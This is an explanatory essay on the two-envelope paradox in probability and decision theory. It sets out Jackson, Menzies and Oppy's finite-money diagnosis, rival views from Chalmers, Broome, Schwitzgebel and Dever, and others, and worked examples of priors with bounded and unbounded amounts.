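# Jackson, Menzies and Oppy on the Two-Envelope Paradox

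## What is the two-envelope paradox?

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in probability theory and in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you are unsure of the outcome. A short calculation appears to show that you should exchange one sealed envelope of money for another, whichever of the two you hold. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, but people disagree about where the calculation goes wrong. One widely cited answer comes from a three-page paper that the philosophers Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy published in the journal *Analysis* in 1994.

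### The switching argument

Two sealed envelopes lie in front of you. Both contain money, and one contains twice as much as the other, but nothing on the outside shows which. You pick one at random. Before you open it, you get the chance to take the other one instead. Write A for the amount in the envelope you chose and B for the amount in the other. The statistician Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out the reasoning in twelve small steps. The part that leads to the first swap comes down to this:

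1. Call the amount in your envelope x.
2. You picked at random, so the chance that you hold the smaller amount is 1/2, and so is the chance that you hold the larger.
3. If you hold the smaller amount, the other envelope contains 2x. If you hold the larger, it contains x/2.
4. So the other envelope contains 2x with probability 1/2 and x/2 with probability 1/2.
5. On average, then, it contains 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x/2 = 1.25x.
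6. That is more than x, so you should swap.

Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, give a numerical example of this switching argument. If your envelope holds £2, the other holds £1 or £4, and the average of those is £2.50. Since the same reasoning applies to any amount x, you can conclude that you should switch without opening your envelope.

The verdict cannot be right. Kenny Easwaran, Alan Hájek, Paolo Mancosu and the same Graham Oppy point out, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems*, that merely choosing one envelope cannot give you a reason to prefer the other. If you had picked the other one, the same six steps would have led you to swap in the opposite direction. Once you have swapped, you can call your new amount y, repeat the steps, and conclude that you should swap back, and so on for ever. If two players hold one envelope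 each, both expect to gain 25 per cent by trading, even though the trade creates no money.

A simple and correct calculation shows that swapping is pointless. Let s be the smaller of the two amounts. Your envelope is equally likely to hold s or 2s, so it holds 1.5s on average, and so does the other envelope. But Gill insists that this does not solve the problem, because the task is to explain what is wrong with the six steps, and a second, better calculation does not explain that.

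Early versions of the puzzle did not involve envelopes. The Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two men who dispute which of them has the finer necktie and agree that the winner must give his tie to the loser. Each reasons that he may lose his own tie but may also gain a better one. Dudley (2010), in a review of Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations*, dates the book to 1942 and thinks the problem probably originated there. Littlewood (1953), in *A Mathematician's Miscellany*, credits the physicist Erwin Schrödinger with a version that uses an endless supply of cards, in which 10ⁿ cards have the number n on one side and n + 1 on the other. Two players each see one side of a card, the lower number wins, and each has reason to bet on himself whatever he sees. Martin Gardner, who wrote popular books on mathematics, replaced the neckties with wallets in 1982 and admitted that he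 could not find a simple way to explain what was wrong with the players' reasoning. Versions with envelopes appeared in the late 1980s, in work by the statistician Sandy Zabell, in puzzle columns by the economist Barry Nalebuff in 1988 and 1989, and in another of Gardner's books.

### Expectations and priors

The fifth step uses an expectation, which is an average weighted by probability. You calculate it by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding the results. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives the simplest case. If you know that the envelopes hold $50 and $100, the expectation of A, written E[A], is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = $75. Neither envelope contains $75. An expectation summarises what you believe about an amount, and it generally differs from the actual amount.

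Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to you. Writers on the paradox usually assume that utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra pound is worth as much to you as the one before, so the option with more money on average is better. This assumption rules out an easy reply to the switching argument. If doubling a sum helped you exactly as much as halving it hurt you, the argument would give you no reason to swap, even if its probabilities were correct.

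The conditional probability P(B = 2a | A = a) is the probability that the other envelope holds 2a, given that yours holds the particular amount a. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A = a. The conditional expectation E[B | A = a] is the average of the possible values of B, weighted by their probabilities given that A = a. You don't need to open an envelope to use either. You can ask what you would expect of B if A were £2, then if A were £4, and so on through the list.

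Such probabilities come from the opinion you must have had, however vague, about the sums a person might put into envelopes. Your prior is that opinion expressed as probabilities before you look. It only needs to cover the smaller amount, because the larger is always its double, so q(s) will stand for the prior probability that the smaller amount is s. Chalmers (1994), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, suggests picturing a sponsor who draws the smaller amount at random from such a distribution and then tosses a coin to decide which envelope gets it. You can also read q as your degrees of belief, and the mathematics does not change.

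With these terms the switching argument becomes precise enough to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry breaks it into three claims, each of which is supposed to follow from the one before:

1. For every amount a, given that A = a, B is equally likely to be 2a or a/2.
2. Therefore, for every amount a, the conditional expectation of B given that A = a is greater than a.
3. Therefore the expectation of B is greater than the expectation of A.

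The arithmetic is correct, since equal chances of 2a and a/2 give a conditional expectation of 1.25a, which is more than a. The last inference relies on the natural idea that if the other envelope looks better whatever yours contains, you can conclude that it is better without knowing what yours contains. So anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that double and half are equally likely at every amount, or that a verdict which holds for each amount also holds overall.

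Dividing the argument this way settles an ambiguity that Gill finds in the original wording. He says that probabilists usually read the sum in the fifth step as an attempt to calculate E[B | A = a], which is the reading used in the three claims. Philosophers more often read it as an attempt to calculate the plain expectation E[B] by averaging over two cases, one where you hold the smaller amount and one where you hold the larger. On that reading, the probabilities of 1/2 are correct, and the mistake is using x for the expected amount in your envelope in both cases. The same letter can't stand for both because you would expect half as much if you learned that yours was the smaller envelope as if you learned that it was the larger. Gill thinks nobody can tell which sum the inventor of the argument had in mind.

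### A game in which the same sum is correct

Nalebuff's puzzle began with a different game, which is a useful check on any proposed solution. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989), someone puts money into an envelope and gives it to Ali. They then toss a fair coin out of sight and fill a second envelope for Baba, with double Ali's amount if the coin lands heads and half if it lands tails. Suppose Ali finds $10. Baba has $20 or $5 with equal chances, which averages $12.50, so Ali gains on average by swapping. The same is true for any other amount she might find, and even if she never looks.

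Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, reduce the game to one envelope. You may keep its unknown contents, X, or bet them on a fair coin toss that either doubles or halves them. The expected value of the bet is 0.5 × 2X + 0.5 × X/2 = 1.25X, so a person who wants as much money as possible on average should take it. The switching argument uses the same calculation, which is correct here. It therefore can't be a mistake in itself to use a letter for an unknown amount or to average a doubling with a halving.

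Ali's reasoning does not work for Baba. Suppose the person with the money always starts by putting $10 in Ali's envelope, and Baba does not know this. Baba finds $5 or $20. If he finds $20, he thinks Ali is as likely to have $40 as $10, when in fact she has $10. Over many rounds his envelope averages $12.50 and hers is always $10, so if he swaps every time, he gives up a fifth of his money on average. His error is to assume that, because the coin is fair, the two possibilities are still equally likely after he has seen his own amount. If he finds $10, then either Ali was given $5 and the coin landed heads, or she was given $20 and it landed tails. Which is more likely depends on how likely $5 and $20 were as opening amounts. Nalebuff shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information. If f is Baba's prior for Ali's amount, the probability that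 she has $20 is f(20) / (f(5) + f(20)), which is 1/2 only if he thought the two amounts equally likely beforehand.

In Ali's game, the coin is tossed after her envelope is filled, so the result is independent of her amount, and knowing the amount would not help her predict it. In the two-envelope game, both envelopes are filled before you pick one at random. Your pick is independent of the pair of amounts, but it need not be independent of the amount you end up holding. Clark and Shackel illustrate this with small numbers. If the envelopes hold £1 and £2, you are equally likely to have either amount. But if you have £2, the envelopes may hold £1 and £2 or £2 and £4, and nothing in the description of the game makes those two pairs equally likely. And if £1 is the smallest sum allowed, a player who holds £1 is certain to gain by switching.

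### When does it pay to swap?

The prior shows exactly how likely double is. Suppose that amounts come in discrete units, as real money does, and that your envelope holds a. This can happen in two ways. The smaller amount may be a, in which case you picked the smaller envelope and the other holds 2a. The prior probability of that pair is q(a), and you had a 1/2 chance of picking as you did, so the joint probability is q(a)/2. Or the smaller amount may be a/2, in which case you picked the larger envelope and the other holds a/2, with joint probability q(a/2)/2. The probability that A = a is the sum of the two. Divide, and the halves cancel:

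P(B = 2a | A = a) = q(a) / (q(a) + q(a/2))

The formula no longer depends on the random pick. It only compares how likely two pairs of amounts are, and you can judge that only from your prior.

To see whether a swap pays, weigh the gain against the loss. If the other envelope holds double, you gain a. If it holds half, you lose a/2. The average gain is therefore

E[B | A = a] − a = (a × q(a) − (a/2) × q(a/2)) / (q(a) + q(a/2))

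and this is positive exactly when q(a) > q(a/2)/2. Ackermans proves the same condition for whole numbers of dollars. (With an odd number of dollars in hand, a/2 is impossible, q(a/2) is zero, and you should certainly swap.) Because the possible gain is twice the possible loss, you break even when the chance of double is 1/3, well short of the 1/2 that the switching argument assumes.

Take an envelope that holds $100, the figure Chalmers uses. The other holds $200 or $50, and everything turns on how probable you thought the pair $100 and $200 was, compared with the pair $50 and $100:

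| Prior probability of $100 and $200, relative to $50 and $100 | Chance that B is $200 | Average of B | Average gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | $125 | +$25 |
| Half as probable | 1/3 | $100 | $0 |
| A quarter as probable | 1/5 | $80 | −$20 |
| Impossible | 0 | $50 | −$50 |

The switching argument takes the top row for granted, at $100 and at every other amount.

The formula holds only for discrete amounts. If the envelopes may contain any positive real number, the prior becomes a density g, a curve under which areas give probabilities, and Chalmers shows that the chance of double is then 2g(a) / (2g(a) + g(a/2)). The extra 2 appears because an amount within a dollar of $100 comes either from a smaller amount in that same range or from one within fifty cents of $50, a range half as wide. If every smaller amount from zero to $1,000 has the same density, a player who finds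 about $100 should think $200 twice as likely as $50.

For discrete amounts, let q(a) be the probability that the smaller amount is a. Double and half are equally likely at every amount only if q(a) = q(a/2) for every a. You would have to think the pair £1 and £2 exactly as likely as the pair twenty doublings up, whose smaller amount is more than a million pounds, and as every pair beyond that. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy deny this. But swapping can have a positive expected gain at every amount under a weaker condition, that q(a) is more than half of q(a/2) at each doubling. Some priors meet this condition if the amounts have no upper limit.

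## What do Jackson, Menzies and Oppy say is wrong, and are they right?

Jackson, Menzies and Oppy discuss only the finite version of the paradox, in which the world holds a limited amount of money. If you know that money is limited, your prior assigns zero probability to sums above some amount. The other envelope then can't be equally likely to hold double or half as much for every amount yours might hold, so the first claim of the switching argument is false. Swapping is reasonable for some amounts but not for others.

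A limit on the money rules out equal chances of double and half at every amount, because equal chances would make each pair of amounts as probable as the pair half its size. After about fifty doublings from £1 and £2, the envelopes would contain more money than exists. You only need to know that there is a limit, not where it lies. Chalmers gives the example of a $1,000 maximum, where anyone who holds more than $500 is bound to lose by swapping.

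### An example with four possible pairs

Suppose the smaller amount is £1, £2, £4 or £8, each with probability 1/4, and a fair coin decides which envelope you get.

| Your amount | Probability | Chance that B is double | Average of B | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/8 | 1 | £2 | +£1 | +£0.125 |
| £2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | £2.50 | +£0.50 | +£0.125 |
| £4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | £5 | +£1 | +£0.25 |
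| £8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | £10 | +£2 | +£0.50 |
| £16 | 1/8 | 0 | £8 | −£8 | −£1 |

At £2, £4 and £8 the switching argument correctly says that the other envelope is worth 1.25 times yours on average. At £1 it understates your gain, and at £16 you are certain to lose £8. You hold £16 in only one game out of eight, but that loss cancels all the gains, so the last column adds up to zero and swapping without looking gains you nothing on average. If you can look first, you do best to swap unless you find £16. That raises your average winnings from £5.625 to £6.625.

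Clark and Shackel show that the total expected gain from swapping is zero for any prior with an upper limit. If the pair is £8 and £16, you gain £8 by swapping when you hold £8 and lose £8 when you hold £16, and these are equally likely because you picked at random. The table puts the gain and the loss in different rows, which makes swapping look good in most rows, but each pair contributes nothing to the total. With a limit there are only finitely many pairs, so you can add the gains and losses in any order and they cancel. The second claim of the switching argument therefore fails along with the first, because the total could not be zero if swapping had a positive expected gain at every amount.

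Making the exceptions rarer does not help. Gill considers priors that make a long run of powers of two equally probable. With twenty equally likely pairs, from £1 and £2 up to £524,288 and £1,048,576, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half your amount in 19 games out of 20. The average gain from switching is still zero, because in one game out of forty you hold the top amount and lose half of it if you switch, which cancels the average gain from the other games.

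### Two objections about probability

Clark and Shackel exaggerate when they write in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, a later reply to critics, that everybody agrees that considerations like these solve the finite cases. One objection is that if a fair coin chose your envelope, the chance that you hold the larger sum is 1/2, and it is hard to see how the world's money supply could change that.

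In the example, the chance that the other envelope holds double is 1 at £1, 1/2 at £2, £4 and £8, and 0 at £16. The average of these chances, weighted by how likely each amount is, is exactly 1/2. But the switching argument requires the chance to be 1/2 given each particular amount. Clark and Shackel's example of the £2 envelope showed that a random pick doesn't guarantee this.

Gill proves that the amount in your envelope must sometimes be a clue to whether it is the larger one. Your envelope holds more on average when it is the larger than when it is the smaller, so learning which one you hold would change your probabilities for the amount inside. Independence is symmetric, so at least some amounts must also change your probabilities for which one you hold. The proof doesn't use the factor of two, so it also covers Kraitchik's neckties.

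Priest and Restall (2008), in *Envelopes and Indifference*, object instead that the story does not supply a prior. If you find $10, the pair may be $5 and $10 or $10 and $20, and you have no information about how probable either was. Depending on the prior, swapping could be a certain loss or a certain gain. They conclude that you cannot calculate an expectation here, and that it is a fallacy to give each possibility a probability of 1/2. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy agree with the last point.

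Priest and Restall trace the conflicting calculations to different ways of filling the envelopes. If someone fills yours first and then tosses a coin to double or halve the sum for the other, as in Ali's game, 1.25 is correct and you should swap. If they fill the other one first, you should keep yours. If they choose two amounts and toss a coin to decide which one you get, the envelopes are worth the same. Since the story doesn't specify which method they used, Priest and Restall recommend indifference. But in the usual story you pick at random from two envelopes that are already full, so they are equivalent no matter how they were filled.

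A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can reply that a prior doesn't have to come from the story. You would be far more surprised to find £10 million in an envelope than £10, so you already have the beginning of a prior. It may be too vague to determine whether you should swap if you find £10. But the diagnosis doesn't depend on one exact prior. The switching argument fails under every prior with an upper limit, because the average gain from swapping unopened envelopes is zero under each of them.

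Schwitzgebel and Dever describe a variation that removes the uncertainty about the prior. The person offering the envelopes, whom you trust completely, gives you a full list of probabilities for amounts from one cent to $20 trillion. They use the case against Langtry, who denies in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2004) that keeping and swapping have expected values when you know so little about the sums. The case also counts against Priest and Restall's explanation. The switching argument is as tempting with the list as without it, so the lack of a prior can't be all that is wrong with the argument.

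### Does the argument need equal chances at every amount?

Jackson, Menzies and Oppy are right about the switching argument if it concerns each possible amount separately, but some versions don't. Ackermans describes one that uses ratios, dividing the amounts in both envelopes by the amount in yours. Yours becomes 1, and the other becomes 2 or 1/2, each with probability 1/2, so E[B/A] = 1.25 under every prior, including the one in the table.

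The mistake in the ratio version comes afterwards, when you conclude that you should take B because the average ratio is greater than 1. E[A/B] is also 1.25, so the same rule would tell you to prefer each envelope to the other. Ratios leave out the size of the sums. If the envelopes hold £8 and £16, switching gains you 100 per cent or loses you 50 per cent, but the difference is £8 either way.

In another version, x names the sum actually in your envelope, whatever it is. You consider only two possibilities, that the other envelope holds 2x and that it holds x/2. Ackermans finds it very plausible that each has probability 1/2, even if x happens to be £16 and you would rule out £32 if you knew that. He relies on the idea that your confidence in something can depend on how you describe it. If you don't know that Ursula von der Leyen is the President of the European Commission, you can be certain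 that she is a woman and unsure whether the President is. Similarly, you can think there is an even chance that the other envelope holds double what is in yours, while being certain that it doesn't hold £32.

Ackermans lists Jackson, Menzies and Oppy among those who reject the probabilities of 1/2 in this version, and notes that others dispute their diagnosis. Katz and Olin argue in *A Tale of Two Envelopes* (2007) that one formulation goes wrong because the states it considers do not exhaust the possibilities, and that another contains a fallacy of conditional reasoning. Terence Horgan argued in 2000 that the calculation yields an unfamiliar quantity, which he called nonstandard expected utility. As Langtry reports Horgan's view, the calculation is correct as far as 1.25x, and the error is to think that rationality requires you to maximise this quantity. Horgan later admitted that his general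 principle for when one may use it was inadequate in several respects.

Langtry denies that the quantity is any kind of expected utility. If it were, keeping your envelope would be worth 16 to you if it held $16 and 32 if it held $32, even though you don't know which it holds. He compares this to a lottery in which buyers know their chance of winning but not the prize. A ticket is not worth a hundred times as much to them if the prize turns out to be $10,000 rather than $100. Langtry and Horgan disagree about what to call the result of the calculation, but neither thinks it gives you a reason to swap.

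These versions show that you can reach the figure of 1.25 without the premise that Jackson, Menzies and Oppy reject. But that premise would be enough to make the ratio version sound. When the averages are finite, the average of B is related to the average ratio by

E[B] = E[A] × E[B/A] + Cov(A, B/A)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if the ratio tends to be low when A is high. In the example, E[A] is £5.625, and multiplying it by 1.25 gives about £7.03. The covariance is about −£1.41, which brings the total back to £5.625. If double and half were equally likely at every amount, the covariance would be zero, and B would be worth 25 per cent more. The covariance is also zero under a weaker condition, that A has the same average when it is the smaller amount as when it is the larger. In the example those averages are £3.75 and £7.50.

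### When can a letter stand for an unknown amount?

In their 2004 draft, Schwitzgebel and Dever call the solution by Jackson, Menzies and Oppy the most frequently cited one for finite amounts and unopened envelopes. As they understand that solution, you may calculate the value of B as 0.5 × 2X + 0.5 × X/2 only if 2X and X/2 each have probability 1/2 for every possible value of X. Schwitzgebel and Dever think this requirement is too strict, and some perfectly good calculations do violate it.

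In one of their examples, you are about to mug Mary when someone else comes round the corner. The newcomer is equally likely to be Terri, who usually carries about half as much money as Mary, or Geri, who usually carries about twice as much. You can estimate the value of waiting for the newcomer as 1.25 times what Mary has. This estimate is reasonable even if Terri carries $101.23 whenever Mary has $84.57, as long as the averages are right.

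A second example is easier to check. You toss a fair coin, and on heads you draw one of three cards, marked 0, 2 and 4. On tails you draw one of two cards, marked 1 and 3. You have a choice of two wagers:

| | Heads | Tails | Value in terms of the card, X | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager A | X/2 | X + 2 | 0.75X + 1 | $2.50 |
| Wager B | 0.7X + 1 | 0.7X | 0.7X + 0.5 | $1.90 |

The average card is 2 whichever way the coin lands, and putting 2 into the formulas gives the correct expected values. But no matter which card you hold, heads and tails are not equally likely. For example, if you hold the 3, the coin must have landed tails.

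Schwitzgebel and Dever replace the strict requirement with two conditions. X must have the same expectation in each case you distinguish, and the payoff in each case must be a linear function of X, that is, a multiple of X plus a constant. These conditions suffice because, if the payoff in case i is mᵢX + bᵢ, the expected payoff is the sum over all cases of P(case i) × (mᵢ × E[X | case i] + bᵢ). When E[X | case i] is the same in every case, you can replace it with E[X] and treat X as a single quantity.

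They also show what happens when either condition fails. Suppose an envelope holds $1, $2, $10 or $20 with equal probability. One wager doubles the money if it is $1 or $2, and another doubles it if it is $10 or $20. Each seems to offer an even chance of X or 2X, but the first is worth $9 and the second $15.75. To see why linearity matters, suppose that an envelope holds $10 if a coin lands heads, and $0 or $20 with equal chances if it lands tails. The average is $10 either way. A wager that pays X on heads and X² on tails is worth $105, while one that pays X² on heads and X on tails is worth $55. The shortcut gives 0.5X + 0.5X² for both.

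The payoffs in the two-envelope game are linear, so the other condition fails. In the four-pair example, the X in "2X" averages £3.75 and the X in "X/2" averages £7.50. If X instead stands for the smaller amount, it averages £3.75 in both cases, and each envelope has an expected value of 1.5 times that, or £5.625.

Despite this objection, the argument about each possible amount still fails, because it explicitly requires equal chances at every amount. But the objection does show that Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's explanation is incomplete. The chances are also unequal in the card game, where the shortcut works, so unequal chances do not by themselves explain why the shortcut fails for the envelopes.

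Anna Mahtani proposed a similar condition in her book *The Objects of Credence* (2024). Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, quotes it as a rule for decision tables: you should describe an outcome so that you expect it to have the same value under each event. "The amount in my envelope" breaks this rule because you expect that amount to be lower if yours is the smaller. Ackermans objects that whether a description passes depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A table with only one event always passes, because there is nothing to compare.

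Ackermans therefore states a condition on the expected values themselves. You can safely compare A and B by measuring both in a unit Z, which may vary, if the possibilities divide into finitely many cases such that A/Z and B/Z are constant within each case and Z has the same finite, nonzero expectation z in all of them. Then E[A/Z] = E[A]/z and E[B/Z] = E[B]/z, so the comparison comes out the same in either unit. The total in both envelopes meets this condition. Your share of the total is 1/3 if you have the smaller amount and 2/3 if you have the larger. These cases are equally likely, so your share averages 1/2, as does the share in the other envelope. The amount in your own envelope doesn't meet the condition, because its expectation differs between the two cases.

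Fusco instead uses diagonalisation, a technique from the philosophy of language. You evaluate a phrase such as "the envelope I actually have" in each possible situation as if that situation were the real one. The phrase then refers to an envelope with x in it if you hold the lesser sum, and to one with 2x if you hold the greater, so keeping and swapping both have an expected value of 1.5x. Fusco prefers this to Horgan's remedy, which would keep phrases like "the amount in my envelope" out of the formulation of decision problems, because she worries that his remedy is too restrictive. Her calculation still uses x for an unknown sum, but this is safe because x is the lesser amount, which has the same expectation in both cases, as Schwitzgebel and Dever require.

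### The puzzle without probabilities

The logician Raymond Smullyan stated the paradox without probabilities. If your envelope holds A, you stand to gain A or lose A/2 by swapping, so the possible gain is greater than the possible loss. But if the envelopes hold s and 2s, you stand to gain s or lose s, so the two are equal. This contradiction doesn't depend on a premise about equal chances, so rejecting such a premise cannot resolve it. Gill's short answer is that "potential gain" and "potential loss" describe different things in the two arguments.

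Langtry constructs a decision problem that also uses no probabilities. You follow the maximin rule, which tells you to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If x is the amount in your envelope, keeping it gives you x, while swapping might give you only x/2, so you should keep. If y is the amount in the other envelope, swapping gives you y, while keeping might give you only y/2, so you should swap. Langtry explains that these comparisons leave out possible outcomes. You don't know what is in your envelope, so keeping it could give you many amounts other than x. In the four-pair example, the worst outcome is £1 whether you keep or swap. The version of the switching argument in which x names your actual amount also leaves out possibilities, since it lists two and the example has eight.

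## Does the paradox return if the amounts have no upper limit?

Chalmers agrees that a limit on the world's money resolves the practical puzzle, but he objects that the mathematical one remains. The switching argument doesn't depend on how much money exists. A prior with no upper limit is possible in principle, even if nobody could pay out the sums, and a single such prior would be enough to revive the argument. Chalmers therefore ignores real currency and lets the envelopes contain any positive amount.

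### Equal chances at every amount

Without a limit, the first claim of the switching argument still requires q(a) = q(a/2) for every a, so the pairs that start at £1, £2, £4 and so on must all be equally probable. No proper prior can satisfy this requirement. If each pair had a probability of one in a thousand, the first thousand pairs would use up the whole probability of 1, and infinitely many pairs would be left over. Any smaller positive probability would also add up to more than 1 over enough pairs, and if every pair had probability zero, the total would be zero. Only an improper prior can satisfy the requirement, because its weights may have an infinite total.

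Littlewood's pack of cards, in which each kind of card is ten times as common as the one before, has the same defect. Nalebuff points out that the chance of drawing a number below any given N would be zero. Littlewood called the distribution a "monstrous hypothesis".

Chalmers reports that Jackson, Menzies and Oppy briefly raise the possibility of infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. He doesn't think infinitely many equal probabilities of that size could add up to 1. If we divide the positive numbers into intervals of length one and give each the same probability c, the total is c + c + c and so on without end. Counting only every other interval should give half the total, but it gives the same endless sum. Only zero and infinity are equal to half of themselves, so the total can't be 1, whether or not c is infinitesimal. A defender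 of infinitesimals could reply that this assumes the usual way of adding infinitely many probabilities, but would then have to supply another.

Gill thinks it is too easy to dismiss the first claim because no proper prior fits it. If you know nothing at all about the smaller amount, he argues, you know nothing about its double either, so your own amount gives you no clue about which one you hold. The weights that express this ignorance are proportional to 1/x, which makes the range from £1 to £2 exactly as probable as the range from £2 to £4. Their total is infinite, but you can cut them off at a very low and a very high amount to get a proper prior. Like Gill's long runs of equally probable pairs, this prior can make the first claim as close to true as you like. But Gill proves that as a prior approaches equal chances, the smaller amount becomes almost certain to lie below any fixed fraction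 of its own average, such as a thousandth.

### Can a proper prior favour swapping at every amount?

The second claim of the switching argument is less demanding than the first, since it only requires that B be worth more than a on average, for every a. In *The Two Envelope Paradox: The Infinite Case*, which follows Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's article in the same issue of *Analysis*, Castell and Batens (1994) concluded that the paradox needs an improper prior. This seems plausible because very large amounts must become improbable under a proper prior, which suggests that someone who holds a large amount should expect the other envelope to hold less.

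Chalmers found an error in their proof. They took the odds that the other envelope holds double rather than half of an amount a to be g(a) to g(a/2), where g is the density of the smaller amount. For continuous amounts, the correct odds are 2g(a) to g(a/2).

Castell and Batens's conclusion depends on the missing 2. You break even on average by swapping when the odds of double to half are 1 to 2. With their odds, swapping would pay at every amount only if g(a) were always more than half of g(a/2). The range from £2 to £4 would then be more probable than the range from £1 to £2, because it is twice as wide, and the range from £4 to £8 would be more probable still. The total probability would be infinite, as they concluded. With the correct odds, g(a) only has to be more than a quarter of g(a/2). Each range can then be less probable than the one before, as long as it is more than half as probable,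 and the total can be 1.

Chalmers gives the example of a density proportional to x^(−1.5), starting from some smallest amount L. Each range (L to 2L, 2L to 4L, and so on) is about 0.71 times as probable as the one before. If you hold less than 2L, the other envelope must contain double. If you hold an amount a of 2L or more, the chance of double is about 0.41, and B is worth about 1.12a on average.

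Nalebuff had already published a prior of this kind in 1989, apparently without realising it. The smaller amount was a power of two, and each power was 1/√2 times as probable as the one before. He calculated that both players would be indifferent to trading, and remarked that they would want to trade if the probabilities fell slightly more slowly. But he had compared pairs two steps apart instead of neighbouring ones. With the correct comparison, his players already gain about 12 per cent on average by trading any amount above the lowest, and a player who trades the lowest amount is certain to double it.

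In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Broome (1995) set out to refute the suggestion that a Bayesian with a prior is safe from the paradox. He called a prior paradoxical if E[B | A = a] is greater than a for every possible a. One of his examples, which Clark and Shackel reproduce, is the density g(s) = 1/(s + 1)² for every positive s, which has no largest or smallest amount. Swapping raises the expected amount when g(a) is more than a quarter of g(a/2). For this prior, that means 1/(a + 1)² must be greater than 1/(a + 2)², which is true for every positive a.

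### Broome's prior, step by step

Broome's best-known example uses only powers of two. The smaller amount is £2ⁿ with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, where n can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. That gives £1 a probability of 1/3, £2 a probability of 2/9 and £4 a probability of 4/27. Each probability is two-thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1.

You could produce this prior with an ordinary die. Start with £1 and roll. If you get a one or a two, stop. Otherwise double the money and roll again. When you stop, put the money in one envelope and twice as much in the other, and toss a fair coin to decide which envelope the player gets.

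Suppose you find £2. Either the pair is £1 and £2 and you picked the larger envelope, which has a joint probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or the pair is £2 and £4 and you picked the smaller, which has a joint probability of 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/9. The odds are 3 to 2 that you hold the larger amount, so the other envelope holds £1 with probability 3/5 and £4 with probability 2/5. Its expected value is £2.20.

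The same odds apply at every amount above £1, because each pair is always two-thirds as probable as the one below it. For all these amounts,

E[B | A = a] = 2/5 × 2a + 3/5 × a/2 = 1.1a

If you hold £1, the other envelope must hold £2.

| Your amount | Probability | Chance that B is double | Average of B | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/6 | 1 | £2 | +£1 | +£0.167 |
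| £2 | 5/18 | 2/5 | £2.20 | +£0.20 | +£0.056 |
| £4 | 5/27 | 2/5 | £4.40 | +£0.40 | +£0.074 |
| £8 | 10/81 | 2/5 | £8.80 | +£0.80 | +£0.099 |
| £16 | 20/243 | 2/5 | £17.60 | +£1.60 | +£0.132 |

The table continues forever, and no row shows a loss. The first claim of the switching argument is false at every amount, since the chance of double is never 1/2, but the second claim is still true. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's objection to equal chances therefore still holds. However, it no longer blocks the argument, because a 2/5 chance of double is enough to give swapping a positive expected gain.

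### Why the expectation must be infinite

On Broome's prior, the smaller amount has an infinite expectation, although every amount you could find is finite. The expectation is the sum of £1 × 1/3, £2 × 2/9, £4 × 4/27 and so on. Each term is a third larger than the last, so the sum grows without limit.

Every paradoxical prior has an infinite expectation, and Gill gives a short proof. Suppose that E[A] is finite. E[B] is the average of E[B | A = a] over all the amounts your envelope might hold. If each of these is greater than a, then E[B] must be greater than E[A]. But you picked at random, so A and B have the same distribution and E[A] = E[B], which is a contradiction. E[A] therefore can't be finite. If both expectations are infinite, there is no contradiction, because adding gains to an infinite sum doesn't make it larger.

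Ackermans has a second proof, which makes it easier to see where the infinity comes from. For discrete amounts, swapping pays at a exactly when q(a) is more than half of q(a/2). Multiply both sides by a, and the condition becomes

a × q(a) > (a/2) × q(a/2)

The left side is what the amount a contributes to the average of the smaller amount, and the right side is what a/2 contributes. If swapping pays at every amount, each contribution is larger than the one before. The average is the sum of endlessly many growing contributions, so it is infinite.

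You can see how narrow the opening is by varying how fast the probabilities fall. Let the smaller amount be £1, £2, £4 and so on, with each pair a fixed fraction as probable as the one before:

| Probability relative to the previous pair | Total of the weights | Average of the smaller amount | Average of B, if a is above £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Infinite | None, since the prior is improper | 1.25a |
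| 2/3 (Broome's prior) | 1 | Infinite | 1.1a |
| 1/2 | 1 | Infinite | a |
| 1/3 | 1 | £2 | 0.875a |

The paradox arises for fractions above 1/2 and below 1. At exactly 1/2 the expectation is infinite, but you only break even by switching at amounts above £1, so an infinite expectation is necessary but not sufficient for a paradoxical prior.

Removing the upper limit does not by itself bring back the paradox. Clark and Shackel describe a prior in which the smaller amount is £1 with probability 1/2, £2 with probability 1/3, £4 with probability 1/9, £8 with probability 1/27, and so on. Each envelope is worth £3.75 on average. If you find £1 or £2, you should expect to gain by switching. Weighted by their probabilities, these expected gains are 1/4 and 1/12 of a pound, which add up to 1/3. If you find £4 or more, you should expect to lose by switching, and the weighted losses of 1/9, 2/27 and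 so on also add up to 1/3. Chalmers proves that gains and losses balance in this way for every prior with a finite expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects both the first and the second claim whenever the expectation is finite.

Chalmers reports that Castell and Batens call infinite expectations "absurd". If they were right, they could rule out Broome's prior on that ground, but Chalmers sees nothing mathematically absurd about infinite expectations. Nalebuff sides with Castell and Batens, at least about expected utility. He objects that if a game had infinite expected utility, you should be willing to pay any price for even a tiny chance of playing it. That objection concerns how much such a game is worth to you. It does not show that Broome's probabilities are inconsistent, and the die procedure eventually stops with probability 1.

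### What happens if you cut the prior off?

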